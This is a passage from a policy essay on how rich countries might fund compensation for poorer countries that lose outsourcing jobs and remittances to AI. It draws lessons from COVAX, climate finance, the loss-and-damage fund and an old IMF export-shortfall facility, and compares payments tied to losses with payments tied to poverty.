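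COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, eventually delivered almost as many doses as it had originally planned. But many arrived after rich countries had vaccinated most of their adults, partly because those countries had bought the early supply and India had restricted exports during its outbreak. A two-year delay would be just as damaging to a family whose payments from abroad have stopped.

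Climate finance gives the best reason for optimism. The total for 2024, from Thwaites (2026), *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, includes private money that public funds helped to attract. Governments' direct spending that year was also broadly in line with their pledges, according to Gabbatiss (2026), *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*. Rich countries can therefore deliver large sums when they set an amount and report on it each year. However, most of those pledges expired in 2025, and their replacements so far total $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion.

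The loss-and-damage fund is the closest precedent for compensating countries harmed by AI, since it pays for climate harm that poorer countries did little to cause. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that governments pledged about $661 million at its launch in 2023 but only $144 million over the next two years. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) lists $197 million in pledges without a signed agreement and another $128 million that donors had signed for but not paid. Countries had already asked for $2.8 billion.

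The fund's first test was a flood in Nepal on 26 August 2026. Two ministers asked for help five days later, and the fund took about two months to set aside some $20 million. That is 0.4 per cent of the cost of recovery, according to Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*. The money still needed final approval, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026). At the climate summit in November, developing countries wanted the fund to consider triggers for rapid payment after a disaster. The EU called such instructions "micro-managing", and the final text mentions rapid payment only indirectly, Hong reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026).

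A levy avoids the wait for pledges but does not guarantee much money. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for climate change, receives 2 per cent of the proceeds from one kind of carbon trading. *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026) counts $222 million raised this way, compared with $1.9 billion in pledges. Prices in that carbon market collapsed in the early 2010s. A levy on AI sales would have a faster-growing base, but it would shrink in the same way if competition made AI very cheap.

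These precedents suggest rich countries might pay a few billion dollars a year fairly soon, but probably not $97 billion. The money may be easier to raise through development banks than through a new UN fund. In 2025 donors cut their core contributions to the UN by 27 per cent but raised those to the World Bank by 6.4 per cent and to regional development banks by 11.9 per cent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds at both the UN and development banks.

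### Paying by loss or by poverty

The best argument for tying payments to losses caused by AI is that they would work like insurance. A Filipino family may rely on a call-centre salary to pay its mortgage, and a Tajik village shop may have bought stock to sell to migrants' relatives. Payments that arrive when those earnings stop, and rise with the size of the loss, can prevent defaults and closures, whereas a steady grant based on average income would barely change. It is also arguably fair for companies and countries that gain from replacing foreign workers to compensate those workers, even if they do not live in the poorest countries.

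One argument for paying by poverty is that it reaches people who never had such jobs. A fund with $6,000 could replace a Manila clerk's pay of $500 a month for a year, or give $1,000 each to six poor households in rural Kenya, as the charity in the earlier trial did. The six households probably need the money more. Paying for losses would also give nothing to a country that might have built an outsourcing industry but now never will. If the money came from existing aid budgets, paying for losses could make the poorest worse off. The main donors' direct aid to the least developed countries fell by 25.8 per cent in 2025, and the OECD urges donors to reserve scarce grants for the poorest.

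Having to prove what caused a loss would make loss-based payments slower and easier to refuse. Nepal waited two months for a provisional decision about a flood, which is easier to tie to a date and place than losses from AI. AI companies and their governments would have good reason to dispute every claim, since accepting one might make them liable for many more.

Poverty is the better basis for lasting grants, but grants based on poverty do little for a middle-income country that needs money quickly in a sudden crisis, whatever the cause. From 1963 to 2009 the IMF had a facility that lent to countries whose export earnings fell temporarily for reasons beyond their control, and from 1979 it could also count workers' remittances. A new version could lend to the Philippines within months without anyone having to prove that AI was responsible. But the old loans were meant to be repaid once earnings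 recovered. Jobs lost to AI may not come back, so lenders would need to offer long repayment periods and cancel part of the debt if the income never returned.
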